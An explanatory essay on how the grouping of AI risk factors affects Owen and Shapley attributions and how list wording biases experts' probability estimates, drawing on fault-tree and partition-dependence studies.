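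The remedy also requires a smallest unit that nobody can divide further. A data point is a fairly natural unit, although Lee and colleagues mention earlier work on suppliers who copy their data to increase their payment. A risk factor can always be divided further, and its summed Shapley values can rise when an analyst splits it into finer factors, as they did for open-weights release in the AI model. The Owen value protects factors in other categories against this, and the remedy gives up that protection to gain another.

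Under the remedy, equally important categories also no longer get equal totals. In the PKU example with two dietary ingredients, the diet would get two thirds and the gene one third.

People who write taxonomies of AI risk may have an interest in the resulting shares. A company that publishes its models' weights would prefer to have open-weights release classified under misuse, where it gets 9 of the 40 units, than under misalignment, where it gets 12. If a regulator asked for summed Shapley values, the release would get 10 units in either category, but the company could instead try to influence how finely the regulator divides the factors.

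## Experiments on how categories shift people's estimates

The calculations so far kept the risk estimates fixed and changed only the grouping. But if experts see the categories while making their estimates, the categories can influence those estimates. The grouping can then change the interaction terms as well as how the Owen value divides them. Switching to the Shapley value would remove only the effect on the division.

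### Fault trees with missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how people judge such a tree when its branches change, using the example of a car that fails to start.

In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe asking participants to estimate how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each branch of the tree, with answers adding up to 100. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups of students saw trees with three of the named branches missing. The researchers told everyone that the named branches probably didn't cover all possibilities. They also tested car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

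| Branch (% of failures) | Students, full tree | Students, pruned tree 1 | Students, pruned tree 2 | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, pruned tree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – | 41.0 | 48.3 |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 | 10.8 | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – | 9.6 | about 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 | 24.8 | – |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – | 5.1 | 7.3 |
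| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 | 2.5 | – |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| All other problems, if people had allowed for the missing branches | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |
| Participants | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |

Students who saw the first pruned tree should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only 14%. Most of the missing share went to the three branches they could still see. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. The mechanics seem to have done somewhat better than that, since they moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. But the two groups of mechanics had only 29 people in total.

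In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail at all. A survey on AI risk that left out structural risk might therefore inflate the shares of misuse and misalignment while lowering the estimate of total risk.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when it was presented as two branches. Splitting a category can raise its Owen total even when the estimates stay the same, so an analyst who splits misuse in two before asking experts for estimates could get both increases.

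Slovic and colleagues attribute the neglect of missing branches to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People who don't see the ignition system on the page may not think of it. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. One is ambiguity, where people may count a missing cause under a branch they can see because it is unclear what that branch covers. The other is credibility, where people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

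### The pull toward equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, show that even when a list of events is complete, people's probability estimates are biased toward equal shares for the events on it. They call this *partition dependence*. They attribute it to people starting with an "ignorance prior", which gives every event the same probability, and not adjusting it enough for what they know. With four events on the list, people would start from 25% each, and with five, from 20%. Analysts often ask experts to assign probabilities to a fixed list of events, so this bias could affect many risk assessments.

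In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, using 603 American participants in 2024. They asked a random half of the participants how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. They asked the others how likely it was that the hottest day next week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Both questions describe the same event, but dividing the probability equally among the possibilities gives that event 50% under the first wording and 14% under the second.

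Each participant answered five questions of this kind in random order, all with the same type of wording. The last column below is the difference between the average answers divided by the difference between the equal shares.

| Event | Equal share, first and second wording | Average answer, first and second wording | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 15% |
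| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 8% |
| IBM rises most among 30 stocks | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 4% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 47% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 31% |

The difference for IBM could easily be chance, and the result for Michigan depended on the statistical test. The weekday question gives the clearest evidence. When people think of seven days instead of two parts of the week, weekdays make up five of the seven options, and the average answer rose by 10 points. This increase also rules out that the second wording just makes people give lower numbers.

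The job question is harder to interpret because 10% was the actual hiring rate as well as the equal share. Participants read part of a letter that called the applicant bright and hardworking but set in her ways, and they knew that the company would hire 10 of 100 applicants. The second wording may have reminded them of this useful information instead of biasing them.

The effects in the repeat were weaker than in 2003 relative to the spread of the answers. By that measure, the weekday effect was a little over half its original size, although the difference between the averages was almost the same, at 10 points compared with 11. Participants in 2003 also chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $50 only if one stock rose more than the other 29. With the first wording 23% gambled, and with the second 11% did. In the repeat the figures were 21% and 24%, which is no clear difference,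 but the original study paid some participants according to their choices and the repeat paid everyone a fixed amount. Wording may change the probabilities people state more than it changes what they do.

The "pull" in the table has a simple interpretation. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judgement as a weighted mixture of what the person believes about an event and its equal share:

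judged probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × equal share

If everyone adopts the list the wording suggests, and λ is the same under both wordings, the last column gives estimates of λ. The estimates range from 4% to 47%, so no single correction would suit every question.

Under the same model, the pull can't explain most of the fault-tree result. With seven branches, each branch must get at least λ/7. The students gave mischief 5.1%, so λ was at most about 36%. A pull of that size would have lowered "all other problems" in the first pruned tree by at most 11 or 12 points, but the students' answer was 33 points too low. People seem both to forget what is missing and to spread their estimates too evenly over what they see.

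### Experience and other remedies

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by pruned fault trees, though they still didn't adjust completely. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that grouping also affects how people divide money among recipients or choose from a menu, though less so for people with more relevant experience.

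However, evidence on these choices is mixed. Ding and Feldman mention one failed and one successful attempt to repeat an experiment from that article, in which people chose sweets from several bowls. They also mention a 2020 study in which experienced personnel managers picked job candidates who varied more on whichever characteristic the researchers had used to group them.

Mechanics find out why hundreds of cars wouldn't start, but AI researchers have no comparable record of catastrophes to learn from. Their expertise may therefore protect them less from the influence of categories than the mechanics' experience did.

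Categories also shift estimates when people give ranges instead of single probabilities. In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. This let them express their ignorance directly, but their answers still depended on which categories were listed.

*Interior Additivity* proposes a remedy based on subtracting one judgement from another. Suppose someone estimates the chance that the warmest day of the week will come by Tuesday, and then the chance that it will come by Wednesday. Both are yes-or-no questions, so an equal split gives each answer one half, and both estimates contain the same λ/2. Subtracting the first estimate from the second removes that term and leaves (1 − λ) times the person's belief that the warmest day will be Wednesday. Estimates found this way for the days in the middle of the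 week have the right proportions to each other. The first and last days need separate treatment because each has only one such question to subtract.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–2014 in which AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put it at around 20%, and technical researchers put it at around 7%. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett instead asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which kinds of catastrophe were most likely, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021).

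Replying to a reader, one author acknowledged that the scenarios were not fully mutually exclusive and advised taking the results "with a grain of salt". Overlap makes shares hard to interpret because two researchers with the same beliefs could count the same catastrophe under different scenarios. The reader had also objected that one question combined catastrophes from using AI too much with catastrophes from using it too little. The author defended combining them because humanity could have avoided both kinds by making different decisions about AI. The fault-tree results suggest that the two kinds together might have seemed more likely if the survey had listed them separately.

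A survey can reveal this kind of bias only if it gives different lists to randomly chosen groups, as Ding and Feldman did with their two wordings. If everyone gets the same list and the answers are spread evenly over the scenarios, the researchers may really consider the scenarios about equally likely, or the list may have made their estimates more even.

### Biased estimates in an Owen division

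In another invented example, researchers believe that attacks using published models account for 60 of 100 units of risk, and the escape of a misaligned model for the other 40. An attack requires open-weights release (W), malicious actors (M) and weak DNA screening (S), while an escape requires only misaligned goals (G). The researchers' answers shift 30% of the way from their beliefs toward equal shares.

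If the survey lists two scenarios, attacks and escape, the judged risk from attacks is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57 units. If it splits escape into escape during testing and escape after deployment, the equal share for attacks falls from half to a third, and their judged risk falls to 52 units. If it instead splits attacks into attacks on people and attacks on crops, the judged risk from attacks rises to 62 units in total. The Owen value then gives W a third of these units if W shares a category with M and S, and half if W shares one with G.

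| Scenarios on the list | Judged risk from attacks | W's share, grouped with M and S | W's share, grouped with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pull | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Attack, escape | 57 | 19 | 28.5 |
| Attack, two kinds of escape | 52 | 17.3 | 26 |
| Two kinds of attack, escape | 62 | 20.7 | 31 |

Grouping raises W's share by half in every row, which is the difference between the last two columns. The differences down each column come from the list. The two effects multiply, so W's share can range from 17.3 to 31 units even though the researchers' beliefs never change. Under the Shapley value, W would get a third of the judged risk in every row, and its share would still vary from 17.3 to 20.7 units.

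An analyst could instead treat catastrophe as a yes-or-no outcome and ask how likely it is when only a given combination of factors is present. Each answer contains the same λ/2. If the analyst also asks how likely a catastrophe is with no factors present and subtracts that answer from the others, the λ/2 disappears and every factor keeps its correct percentage. If the analyst sets this baseline to zero without asking, the λ/2 stays in every other estimate, and the Owen value divides it equally among the categories.

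For rare events, this error can be large even when the pull is weak. In the earlier five-factor model, the total risk was 40 per 1,000, and misuse accounted for 60% of that risk when W was grouped under misuse. A pull of only 4% would raise the total to 58.4 per 1,000, of which 20 would come from the bias, and reduce the misuse share to 51%.

Assigning lists at random would let an analyst estimate the pull and correct for it. In the attack example, one group would give attacks 57 units and the other 52. The equal shares differ by a sixth, so the pull is six times the 5-point difference, or 30%, and the researchers' belief is (57 − 15) / 0.7 = 60. But multiplying by six also magnifies chance differences between the groups. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, near the lower end of what Ding and Feldman found, 75 respondents split into two equal groups would give the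 estimated pull a standard error of about 28 percentage points, nearly as large as the pull. Even 600 respondents would reduce it only to about 10 points.
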